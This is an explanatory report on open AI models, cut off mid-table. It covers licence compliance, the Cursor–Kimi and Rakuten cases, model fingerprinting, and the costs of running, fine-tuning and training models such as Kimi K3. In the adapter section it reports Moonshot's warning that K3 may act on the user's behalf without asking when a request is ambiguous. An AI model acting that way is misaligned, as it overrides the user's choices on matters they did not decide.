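A licence that no court would enforce can still work if people follow it. Compliance is fairly easy to check, because developers publicly share many models on Hugging Face and many of the programs that use them on GitHub. Researchers at Queen's University in Canada have audited the two sites twice.

### From a model's licence to an application's

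In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected the records of about 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models in April 2025. They took the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched GitHub for Python programs that named them. They kept only programs with commands that load a model, to exclude those that only mentioned one in a comment. This left about 136,000 projects using 6,999 models. They used one tool to identify the licences in each project and another to compare them with the model's licence, using a table of which licences are compatible.

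| Step | Links checked | Share in conflict | Most common conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 79,667 | 17.5% | Share-alike data, permissive model |
| Model to application | 362,424 | 35.5% | Model under a machine-learning licence, permissive application |
| Dataset to application | 204,307 | 25.0% | Share-alike data, permissive application |

The 35.5 per cent figure depends heavily on one rule. Machine-learning licences, such as RAIL and Meta's licence for Llama, commonly require anyone who builds on the model to pass on its terms, so Jewitt and colleagues counted a conflict whenever an application built on such a model had only a permissive licence. These cases make up 84.9 per cent of the conflicts at this step. When they checked the same links with the European Commission's table, which has no such rule, the rate fell to 3.2 per cent, and with the table from an earlier study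 it was 1.1 per cent.

Jewitt and colleagues see this as a fault in the older tables, which do ignore the terms of machine-learning licences. But a program that loads a model by name usually contains no copy of it. The user's computer downloads the weights from Hugging Face, which still displays the original licence, and the program's MIT licence covers only the programmer's code. Many of the conflicts may therefore be failures to warn users about the model's terms, which is less serious than removing those terms.

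The licence conflicts also look like carelessness, because in 86.4 per cent of those between a model and an application, the program could suggest another licence for the application that would have resolved the conflict.

Fine-tuned models are better evidence of real breaches, because they contain a changed copy of the original weights. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, from the same university, traced licences from one model to the next on Hugging Face and found that 34.8 per cent of the patterns were incompatible. In the most common conflict, a model's licence forbade commercial use but its descendant's licence allowed it. Uploaders had left more than half of the licence and derivation-method fields empty. Filling the gaps with predicted values raised the incompatible share to 36.8 per cent.

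### Permissive labels without the licence text

Permissive licences require so little that they are a good test of whether developers read licences at all. Anyone who passes on a copy of an MIT or Apache 2.0 work must include the licence text and keep the copyright notices. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 28,724 supply chains in which the dataset, the model and the application all had permissive labels. Only 2.3 per cent of the datasets and 3.2 per cent of the models came with both the licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2 per cent of the applications.

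Large organisations did no better. For the 15 most-followed verified Hugging Face organisations in the sample, 7 of 462 models and datasets had both items.

| Organisation | Models and datasets checked | With licence text and copyright notice |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 133 | 0 |
| Google | 116 | 0 |
| Ai2 | 79 | 3 |
| Microsoft | 58 | 1 |
| Intel | 15 | 3 |
| Ten others, including OpenAI and Nvidia | 61 | 0 |

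These companies have not necessarily broken any licence, because a developer needs no permission to publish its own model. But if it labels the model Apache 2.0 and leaves out the licence text, people who build applications on the model receive no copy to pass on. In the sample, 907 applications depend on one such model, the small language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

Jewitt and colleagues warn that such users may have no valid permission. That seems unlikely when the model's owner chose the label, since a court probably wouldn't let Google label a model Apache 2.0 and then sue someone for relying on the label. The risk is greater when someone else uploads the model with the wrong licence label.

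The 2026 audit also tested whether notices survived in the few cases where the original had them. Only 16 of 58 models kept the dataset's notice, and applications kept the model's notice in 121 of 2,104 model-to-application links. The test looked for the exact words, so it missed rephrased notices, and again most of the applications probably contained no copy of the model. The figures are a better measure of how quickly credit disappears than of the number of breaches.

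Part of the difference between models and applications comes from the design of Hugging Face and GitHub. Programmers on GitHub expect to find a file called LICENSE among the code, whereas on Hugging Face an uploader names a licence in the model's description. Even so, one study that Jewitt and colleagues cite found no licence file in 34 per cent of GitHub projects.

Enforcement also requires knowing what a model came from. Of the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025, 29.6 per cent were listed with the model they started from and 7.1 per cent with a training dataset. A programmer trying to enforce a licence like CCAI, whose duties begin with training, would have no listed dataset to check for the other 93 per cent.

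### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

On 19 March 2026 the makers of Cursor, a popular programming tool, launched a coding model called Composer 2. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that they presented it as their own and did not name any model it came from. A developer experimenting with the setting for where Cursor sends its requests then saw a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl", according to a post reproduced in Çelebi's *Cursor admits Composer 2 based on Moonshot AI’s Kimi 2.5* (2026).

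Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5 has an MIT licence with one added condition, which a user quoted on Cursor's forum in *Share your experience with Composer 2!* Commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must "prominently display 'Kimi K2.5' on the user interface", even if they use only a derivative of the model. Because the condition depends on use in a product, it also covers hosted access. The earlier Kimi K2 has the same condition, according to AboutCode's licence database entry *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*. Moonshot changed its terms again for Kimi K3 (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

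Moonshot employees also raised the licence issue, in posts that soon disappeared. In *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5*, a post on a personal blog, deepakness recalls speculation that Cursor had paid for permission after the fact, but thinks the employees had not known about an existing arrangement.

According to the same blog, Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, first posted an explanation that left out Kimi's name, then added it when people objected. He said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base". On 20 March Moonshot's official account congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks under "an authorized commercial partnership" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The *Composer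 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the same month, names Kimi K2.5 as the base.

Public pressure made Cursor name its source within days, but the case is much weaker evidence that the display clause works. A private agreement can replace the terms of a public licence, and if this one did, Cursor may never have had to display anything. Outsiders cannot tell without seeing the agreement. The dispute also did not test whether the clause would legally bind Cursor, and the developer found the base model only because Cursor had left the model's name in the identifier.

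Knowing the base model mattered for a reason unrelated to its licence. Faisal (2026), in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*, reports that Cursor told two US House committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk.

### Rakuten AI 3.0

Two days before Cursor's launch, the Japanese internet company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0, a model it had developed in a programme run by the Japanese government (Rakuten, 2026). Rakuten's description of the model credits "the open-source community" without naming anyone, and gives the size as 671 billion weights, of which the model uses 37 billion for each token. Both figures match DeepSeek-V3's. The description of *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, a compressed version published by an account called rakuten-junliu, names DeepSeek-V3's architecture.

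This makes it likely that Rakuten started from DeepSeek's weights but does not prove it, because anyone may train new weights for a published design. Rakuten's obligations would depend on which version it used. The original V3 came with use restrictions that Rakuten would have had to pass on, while a later version under the MIT licence would have required it only to include the copyright notice and licence text. Rakuten released its model under Apache 2.0 and named no source, so users cannot tell from the description which terms apply. But it did publish the weights, so anyone with enough storage can compare them with DeepSeek's, a check that Cursor's customers could not make on Composer 2.

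### Identifying a hosted model from its answers

Someone with only hosted access to a model can't take it apart the way Andrew Miklas took apart the Linksys firmware, but they can ask it the same questions many times and compare the patterns in its answers with those of known models, which is called fingerprinting. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a method that measures the distance between two models' single-token answers. The distance between genuine copies of the same model is typically about 0.140.

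| Model tested | Closest known models | Distance | What is known of its origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmyra X5, from the company Writer | Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model | 0.141 | Marketed as Writer's own |
| Cogito v2.1 | Three versions of DeepSeek | 0.268–0.308 | Trained from DeepSeek-V3 |
| Nvidia's Nemotron Super 49B | Qwen models | 0.303 | Trained from Llama 3.3 |

The method in *One Token Is Enough* could not distinguish Palmyra X5 from Qwen. The paper presents this as a statistical finding, alleges no intent, and allows for innocent explanations. Even a certain match would not establish a licence breach, because Qwen3-235B is under Apache 2.0, which lets a company offer hosted access under another name without telling its customers.

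The other two rows show that the evidence weakens quickly when a company trains a model further. A distance of about 0.3 pointed to the right family for Cogito but the wrong one for Nemotron, because Nvidia's training had obscured the traces of Llama. If Robinson's figures are right, Cursor used three times as much computing on Composer 2 as had gone into its base, so a fingerprint might well have failed to identify Kimi as the base.

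Settings can also cause the method to misidentify a model. *Forty Questions* (2026) tested a service that was supposed to offer Kimi K2.5 but answered like the older Kimi K2. When the researchers turned off reasoning (the working that a model writes out before it answers) on other Kimi K2.5 services, all three that gave usable answers also looked like Kimi K2. The first company might have substituted an older model or only changed a setting.

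An investigator who has the weights can also compare the calculations inside two models, as *AttnDiff* (2026) does. That paper still warns that a wrong match could lead to unjustified accusations against honest open-source developers, and recommends human review of the results. For a hosted model, a fingerprint match is enough to justify questioning the company, but proof would normally have to come from the company's own records. A court can order the company to produce them if someone with the right to sue brings a case.

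### Who can bring a case

A large free program such as the Linux kernel has many copyright holders who can sue, so a company that satisfies one still has to deal with the others. Some copyright holders do sue and win. Jewitt and colleagues cite Entr'Ouvert v. Orange, in which a Paris appeal court awarded substantial damages in 2024 for breaches of the GPL.

An open-weight model usually comes from one company, so enforcement depends on whether that company wants to act. Moonshot had little reason to act, because it had a commercial partnership with Cursor to protect and the story advertised its model. If copyright does not cover weights, the developer must also show that the other side agreed to the licence terms, which is harder when the other side got the model through a third company such as Fireworks.

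Users are in an even worse position. The person who quoted the display clause on Cursor's forum could ask why Cursor had not followed it, but had no right to an answer. The Software Freedom Conservancy can act for programmers who do not want to sue on their own. A community that trained a model could appoint a similar body, if the community had any rights to enforce.

### Publicity in place of courts

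Cursor named its source within days, while Linksys took months to release its code under pressure from lawyers. But Cursor's case was unusually easy because many programmers knew the product, anyone could understand the evidence, and admitting the truth did the company almost no harm. If Kimi K2.5 had been under the ModelGo share-alike licence, Cursor would have had to give its customers the weights of Composer 2. A few days of embarrassment would probably not have made it do so. Router and television makers knew that the Conservancy could expose them, and many still risked a lawsuit rather than comply.

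Publicity is also useless against thousands of small lapses, since no newspaper will report that a model lacks a copy of the Apache licence. Norms might work better, and the norm of keeping the licence seems stronger for copyleft than for other licences. In the 2025 audit, applications kept a copyleft licence in 25.3 per cent of links from copyleft models, but kept a machine-learning licence in only 0.4 per cent of links from models with one. The comparison is rough, because copyleft models are rare and the people who choose them may already prefer copyleft for their own work.

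Hugging Face could fix many of the lapses. Its policy already requires the licence text, according to Jewitt and colleagues, but the site does not enforce this. It could ask for the text at upload and warn anyone whose chosen licence conflicts with the original model's. These checks would help people who are willing to comply but have not thought about licensing. They would not affect a company that fine-tunes a shared model on its own servers and sells hosted access under a new name, because it never has to upload the model to Hugging Face.

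## Who can run and change a very large open model

A company can fine-tune a shared model on its own servers only if they are large enough to hold it. Most people who may legally run Kimi K3 don't have a machine that can. Moonshot released its weights on 27 July 2026 as a 1.56-terabyte download, about eleven thousand times the size of the Linksys download, which volunteers handled on home computers.

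### The hardware for Kimi K3

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the model 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion take part in producing any one token. Diogenes, in *Kimi K3*, a set of notes on the report, has the more exact total of 2.78 trillion. The cloud company behind Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) measured the download to the byte, which gives the space each weight takes up:

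1,560,936,091,448 bytes × 8 ÷ 2.78 trillion weights ≈ 4.5 bits per weight

Developers usually train models at 16 bits per weight. Moonshot prepared K3 for four-bit storage during the later stages of training. The stored model averages four and a half bits per weight because it also includes scaling numbers shared by blocks of weights, and some parts of the model keep more precision.

For a model to answer at a useful speed, its weights have to be held in the memory of accelerators, the processors (often called GPUs or cards) that do the arithmetic. The table shows the fewest cards that could hold 1,561 gigabytes and the number in the standard set-ups listed in SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a guide to one of the main programs for running large models.

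| Nvidia card | Memory per card | Fewest cards by division | Cards in SGLang's set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 32 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 12 | 16 |
| B200 | about 180 GB | 9 | 16 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 6 | 8 |

The real numbers are higher partly because the software splits every layer evenly across the cards. The number of cards must therefore divide both K3's 96 attention heads and its internal width of 7,168, which limits it to 32 at most. Sixteen H100s would each have to hold 98 gigabytes, more than they can, so the next number that works is 32. The cards also need room for the conversations in progress. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of the rival program vLLM, the model "can barely fit" even on a server with eight B300s.

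Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100s for $64 an hour, or $2 a card. Running it continuously would cost about $47,000 a month, or $560,000 a year. These prices are for spare capacity that Hyperstack can take back at any time, so a dependable service would cost more. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI recommends an even more expensive setup of 64 or more accelerators, because K3 runs more efficiently on a large group of closely connected cards.

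### Why the idle weights need memory too

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its weights belong to groups called experts. Each layer that has experts contains 896 of them, and a small component called a router picks 16 for each token. The selection can differ from token to token and from layer to layer, and nobody can predict it, so all the experts have to be kept in memory. K3 therefore needs about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 104 billion weights, but as much memory as one with 2.78 trillion.

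The idle experts could be kept on a disk, but the model would then run very slowly. Each token needs 104 billion weights, which fill about 58 gigabytes at 4.5 bits each. A fast solid-state disk reads perhaps 7 gigabytes a second, so fetching the weights for one token would take about eight seconds, and a 100-word answer would take nearly twenty minutes. The reasoning K3 does before it answers would add to that time. Keeping the most-used parts in memory would help somewhat. *Kimi K3 GGUF* (Faizee) mentions a Mac with 64 gigabytes of memory that runs K3 from its disk in this way.

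Ordinary server memory is slower than an accelerator's memory but much faster than a disk. In a thread on the Hugging Face page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, one user planned to run the model from second-hand server memory on a machine costing $6,000 to $9,000 in total, and expected three to six tokens a second. The user had not built the machine and assumed the model had about 50 billion active weights, half the real number. Another commenter said 128 gigabytes of suitable used memory cost about $1,800. At that price, the memory alone would cost about $22,000.

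Compressing the model is more practical. Unsloth, which publishes compressed copies of open models, has a 594-gigabyte version of K3 that needs at least 610 gigabytes of memory. At 1.7 bits per weight, it is a much less precise copy. qtum, the account that published *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, ran similar versions on a single server with eight H100s and two terabytes of ordinary memory. Renting eight H100s would cost $16 an hour at Hyperstack's rate.

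For one version, qtum also dropped 64 of the 896 experts. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 1.92 to 1.96, a difference within the margins of error. Perplexity can miss losses on difficult tasks, so this is weak evidence that the smaller copy is as good. Still, one person was able to change K3 and share the result without doing any further training of the model.

### Changing a habit with an adapter

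Moonshot warns that K3 may make decisions on the user's behalf when a request is ambiguous, which it attributes to training that emphasised long, difficult tasks. A city office that wants K3 to ask first can write this into the model's standing instructions, as Moonshot recommends, at no cost. If K3 still too often acts without asking, the next cheapest change is to add an adapter.

The usual kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves each original table of weights, W, alone and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A:

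W′ = W + (α ÷ r) × BA

Here the rank r sets how thin the two tables are, and α sets the strength of the change. If W has 7,168 rows and 7,168 columns, it contains 51.4 million numbers. With a rank of 32, B and A together contain about 459,000, or 0.9 per cent as many. *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire* (Duan, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual range as 0.1 to 1 per cent.

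Training an adapter still means running text through the whole model. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes a 12-hour run on 64 GB300 cards that trained a rank-32 adapter on mathematics. K3 correctly answered 13 of the 30 problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition before the run and 23 after it. At Hyperstack's price for the older and cheaper H100, the run's 768 card-hours would cost about $1,500.

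That gain probably overstates how much mathematics K3 learned from the adapter. The test cut every answer off at 4,096 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong. K3 normally reasons for much longer than that, so it may mostly have learned to finish within the limit. This is encouraging for the city office, which also wants to change how the model habitually behaves.

An adapter is a poor way to remove what a model has learned because it leaves the original weights unchanged. Anyone who deletes the adapter has the old K3 back. Without Moonshot's training data, the office also cannot look up which examples trained K3 to act without asking. It has to write new examples and test whether training on them overrides the effect of the old ones.

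The office would not have to rent cards itself. Fireworks AI sells adapter training for K3 and charges by the token for use. Services like this can be cheap because LoRA allows many customers' training runs to share one base model, as *Fine-Tuning Simplified* explains. But the customer can leave only if the host lets her take the adapter.

### Full fine-tuning and a new start

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. While the training runs, the computer has to store several other numbers for each one. This is a common arrangement with Adam, a widely used optimiser (the procedure that decides how far to move each weight):

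| What the computer stores | Bytes per weight | For all of K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for the calculation | 2 | 5.6 TB |
| Gradients, which give the direction of each change | 2 | 5.6 TB |
| A more precise copy of the weights | 4 | 11.1 TB |
| Adam's two running averages | 8 | 22.2 TB |
| Total | 16 | 44.5 TB |

That is more than 28 times the size of the download, and it would fill 556 H100s with no room left for the text. At $2 an hour per card, they would cost about $1,100 an hour. Moonshot used a version of Muon, an optimiser that keeps one running average where Adam keeps two. This cuts the total to about 33 terabytes, or 417 cards.

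A firm that can afford this can teach K3 much more than an adapter could hold, such as a language it handles badly, while still building on everything K3 learned in pretraining. Developers normally protect a model's old skills by mixing some of the original data in with the new. Outsiders don't have the original data, so they have to guess at a substitute.

Only new pretraining would let a community choose the data, the languages and the model's structure, and without Moonshot's data this would produce a different model rather than a corrected K3. The scale is also hard to match. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot trained K3's predecessor on 15.5 trillion tokens, and codepointer reports in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that Moonshot trained K3 on tasks in 51 million simulated computers. Moonshot has released the software that ran them, but the cost of computing keeps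 others from using it at that scale.

### What else changes during fine-tuning

Training a model for one job can make it worse at others. Li, Ye and colleagues (October 2026) measured this effect in *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, using three mixture-of-experts models with 20 to 30 billion weights. They trained adapters for mathematics and for sorting requests by intent, then tested the models on MMLU-Pro, which covers general knowledge and reasoning, and on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions.

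| Where the adapter goes | Average score on the new task | Change in MMLU-Pro | Change in IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers only | 61.7% | −10.4 points | −7.9 points |
| A bypass around the experts | 68.6% | −3.3 points | −3.6 points |
| Attention layers and a bypass | 67.0% | −1.8 points | −1.0 point |
| Each expert's own weights, at rank 1 | 68.5% | +0.8 points | −1.4 points |

A user can add a skill and keep nearly all of the model's other abilities, but putting the adapter in the wrong place seriously damages them. In the worst case, Li and colleagues used a published method to train Qwen3 on the sorting task, and the model's IFEval score fell from about 34 to 18. Their redesign raised it to 36 but lowered the score on the sorting task by about two points.

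These losses may be somewhat larger than a careful user would see, because Li and colleagues chose each training speed by the score on the new task alone. Their models are also about a hundredth of K3's size, and a larger one might behave differently. Still, anyone who changes a model has to retest it on everything they use it for, which a hobbyist will seldom do thoroughly.

### Smaller open models

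K3 is unnecessary for many purposes. Mozilla compared the best models that fit on different kinds of hardware, using scores from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in September 2026. The best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top model, and the best that fits on one graphics card scored 23 points below. The leading models score around 60, so a ten-point loss is noticeable and a 23-point loss is more than a third of the total.

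Open models that fit on one server have probably improved since. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026) presents an open model with 375 billion weights, 23 billion of them active. The model beats two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a test of customer service in banking but is clearly weaker on expert-level science. At K3's 4.5 bits per weight, it would take up about 211 gigabytes, a third of the memory in a server with eight H100s.

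A model of about 30 billion weights takes up 17 gigabytes at that precision, so it fits on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Old server parts can run larger models. Another participant in the thread about second-hand memory described servers costing about $2,200 each, and reported running a heavily compressed DeepSeek V4 Flash at 15 tokens a second without a graphics card.

Phones can run models with a few billion weights, because four billion take up only a little over two gigabytes. People choose models of this size for one job, so a general index is a poor guide to them. The cassava model that Mozilla describes, for example, only has to recognise diseased leaves.

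Small models are also far cheaper to change. A full fine-tune of a model with eight billion weights needs about 128 gigabytes of memory, or two H100s. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists a hosted price of $0.44 per million tokens for training an adapter on a model of that size, so training on ten million tokens would cost $4.40. An individual can afford to repeat an experiment many times at that price.

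### Hosting a model together

A thousand people could rent Hyperstack's 32 cards together for $47 a month each. The server in Hyperstack's test accepted up to 49 requests at once, so this would work as long as fewer than one person in twenty was waiting for an answer at any moment.

Memory would probably run out first. Hyperstack advertises K3's full context of a million tokens, but its log shows room for only 140,352 tokens across all users. If 49 people were using it at once, each would have fewer than 2,900 tokens, enough for a short question but not for a long report.

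The group would not save money either. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of output, and Willison found that most of the seven companies offering K3 on its release day charged the same. A member's $47 would buy about three million tokens at that price. To produce that much for every member, the group's cluster would have to generate almost 1,200 tokens a second, day and night.

A user on the page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* reported getting 147 tokens a second from 16 H200 GPUs with 54 requests running, though the speed was still rising as requests were added. Specialist hosts do far better. LMSYS reached 2,633 tokens a second per GPU on newer hardware by splitting the stages of the work across servers. That figure probably includes the text users send as well as the text the model generates.

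People who host K3 together would therefore be paying for privacy and permanence, which may well be worth the money to a group of hospitals. Most other groups would do better with a smaller model. *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer, explains how to run a one-trillion-weight Kimi model on a single server of the centre's shared cluster. Even at $2 per card an hour, which is low for H200s, that server would cost about $11,700 a month, or $12 for each of a thousand members.

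### Why open models reach production less often

In 2026 Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed developers who build with AI. They found that 79 per cent used open models, 71 per cent used closed ones, and half used both. But among 954 professional developers, open models reached production, meaning use by customers or staff, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

A larger sample of 1,411 developers named the obstacles they had met with open models:

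- cost of infrastructure or computing: 27 per cent
- security, privacy or compliance: 26 per cent
- maintenance and updates: 24 per cent
- difficulty of deployment, hosting or scaling: 23 per cent
- lack of specialised support: 22 per cent
- difficulty of fine-tuning: 18 per cent
- a model that was not good enough: 17 per cent

Mozilla attributes the gap to tooling rather than capability or budget. The low figure for poor performance supports its claim about capability. On budget, Mozilla points out that larger companies get closed models into production more often than smaller ones do, but company size makes no such difference for open models. It also compared developers who had given up on open models with those who still used them (1,410 in all). Both groups complained about cost equally often, but those who had given up complained more about operations.

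Still, cost is at the top of the list, and a survey of people who have tried open models misses anyone the price had already put off. Tooling and cost are also hard to separate. The user with 16 H200s first tried vLLM, which loaded about 130 gigabytes onto each card when 98 should have been enough, and then had to fix two other faults before SGLang would start. A company that sells hosted access does this work once for all its customers, while everyone who runs their own copy has to repeat it or pay someone who can do it.

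### Individuals, universities, cities and firms

| | Running K3 | Changing K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Through a host, or for a few rented hours | Adapters, through a host |
| University | For research projects, on shared computers | Adapters |
| City | Affordable, but hard to justify except for confidential work | Adapters |
| Large firm | Yes | Adapters or full fine-tuning |

An individual who rents Hyperstack's cluster for an afternoon would spend the first 43 minutes, and about $46, downloading and starting the model. Copying remains the most practical freedom, since K3 fits on a two-terabyte disk and anyone can share an adapter as a separate file. Someone who wants to run and change a model at home without asking anybody would realistically have to choose one that fits on a graphics card.

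A university has a stronger case for using shared computers, and a research group could plausibly request the 768 card-hours an adapter takes. If the group has the weights on machines it can use, it can also study K3's internal workings.

For a city with 10,000 employees, the $560,000 a year for K3 is only $56 per employee, but 49 requests at a time is few for that many people. One server with eight H100s would cost about $140,000 a year at the same rate and could run a model like K2-Horizon with plenty of memory left for long documents. The city would also need people to maintain the server, and the survey suggests that such projects tend to fail at maintenance.

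A large firm can do nearly everything except repeat Moonshot's pretraining. Renting 556 H100s for a week of full fine-tuning would cost about $187,000. According to Interconnected, Moonshot's licence lets a firm use K3 internally without paying, but large companies that resell access need a separate agreement.

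## What it costs to train a frontier model, and what communities have trained

People who can run and fine-tune Kimi K3 still depend on Moonshot or another developer for the next model. To make their own, they would have to pay for pretraining. Most of that cost is for computation, so anyone who knows a model's size and how much text it was trained on can estimate it reasonably well.

### Estimating the cost of one run

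Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. The computer multiplies a number by the weight and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations, and working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more. The rule of thumb for the AI Act's threshold uses this figure of six. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the active weights count.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into money like this:

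cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per card-hour

Denain and Wu assume a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, which is right for an H100 or for the H800, its Chinese-market version, and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. They assume 15 to 35 per cent utilisation for pretraining. Utilisation is the share of peak speed a run achieves, and it is low because the cards spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

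Take a model with K3's 104 billion active weights, and suppose its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens, about twice as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2. At 30 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour:

- 6 × 104 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 1.9 × 10^25 operations
- 989 trillion × 0.30 × 3,600 ≈ 1.07 × 10^18 operations per card-hour
- 1.9 × 10^25 ÷ 1.07 × 10^18 ≈ 17.5 million card-hours
- 17.5 million × $2 ≈ $35 million

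Training on ten thousand cards would take 73 days. The cost comes to $23 million under the most favourable of Denain and Wu's assumptions and $105 million under the least favourable, so the formula gives little more than the order of magnitude. For DeepSeek's V3, it gives 3.1 million card-hours, close to the roughly 2.8 million the company reported.

Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the computer adjusts the weights according to how well it did, costs more per operation. The model writes its attempts token by token, and during this the cards are idle most of the time while data is moved from memory. Denain and Wu put utilisation for this stage at 5 to 20 per cent in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix. At 10 per cent, each operation costs three times as much as in the example. Developers seldom publish enough about this stage for outsiders to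 estimate its cost well.

### Everything before the final run

The final training run of DeepSeek's V3 cost $5.6 million, at $2 per GPU hour. Many people took that for the cost of developing the model, but before a final run, a developer tries out ideas on smaller models, generates training text and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on final training runs with their total spending on computing for research and development.

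| Company | Period | Research and development computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

If the same shares applied to the $35 million run, its developer would spend between $155 million and $365 million on computing in all.

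A community might need less, since it could learn from what others have published. For this reason, Denain and Wu expected followers to put a larger share of their computing into final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. Z.ai doesn't fit. Three companies are too few to settle the matter, and the share of MiniMax's computing that went into final runs falls to about 12 per cent if its video models are excluded.

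The pattern also appears in a far smaller project. Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, describe a Tamil language model they released in October. By the formula, its pretraining should have cost about $1,400, but they used about $13,900 in computing credits and paid services. Part of the difference went to an earlier model that held conversations badly. For about three weeks, their training attempts failed because the cards lost their connection to each other or the run would not resume. When a run finally worked, the rented machine shut down before anyone had copied the final weights, and they had to repeat the last 4,221 steps.

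The $13,900 includes no wages. Most of the human effort on the first model went into its data. Kumaresan started collecting Tamil text five months before writing any code. The team's computers had to convert 625,048 scanned pages to text, and people then had to read samples of the text that the filters had removed. Of 41 passages that one rule had rejected, 37 were usable Tamil.

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that chips and staff were the two largest expenses for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini. Data can also lead to legal expenses, as when Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the Bartz suit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

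### How the frontier's costs have grown

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The run took about 5 × 10^26 operations. At the same $2 an hour, the formula gives a cost of about $940 million, or more if much of the training was reinforcement learning.

Cottier and colleagues found in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, and forecast that it would exceed $1 billion by 2027. The forecast has held up well, though exactly how well is hard to say. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the record has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars. These estimates count only electricity and the share of the chips' life that a run used up, so they are lower than rental prices.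 If Grok 4 set the record, costs rose tenfold in 28 months, slightly faster than forecast. If no run had cost more by July 2026, growth since Grok 4 has been slower. But the leading companies no longer publish the figures, so the absence of a higher estimate is more likely due to secrecy than to a lack of more expensive runs.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a steeper recent trend. Since 2020, the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year and the cost of training them 3.5-fold a year. Cost has grown more slowly mostly because chips have improved, with a dollar buying 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023.

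Companies' accounts show larger sums, but they combine the costs of training and serving customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). Epoch AI, relying on press reports, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on training models at $4.1 billion, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion.

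Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. About half of its computing in 2025 went to research and development. If that share holds, and final training runs still take a tenth of that half, OpenAI will spend about $2.4 billion this year on the final runs of all its models combined. This is a guess based on two old ratios, but it would be surprising if the true figure were below $1 billion.

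A frontier developer also has to commit money years ahead. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company's filing to sell shares lists contracts for $630 billion of computing, and that it must pay for 70 per cent of that whether or not it uses the capacity. No cooperative or university could make such a commitment, but a government could, though it would have to justify the spending to voters.

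### Four models from public and community projects

Public bodies, charities and volunteers have nevertheless pretrained models from scratch. The table applies the same formula to four of these models, assuming 30 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour. The last row shows how many times larger the largest known training run at the time was than the project's own. That run was Google's PaLM for BLOOM and Grok 4 for the other three.

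| | BLOOM | Apertus 70B | Olmo 3 32B | Agaram 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | July 2022 | September 2025 | November 2025 | October 2026 |
| Organiser | BigScience, led by Hugging Face | Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre | Ai2 | Kumaresan and two volunteers |
| Main funder | French research bodies | Swiss taxpayers | Ai2, a nonprofit | Computing credits and the team |
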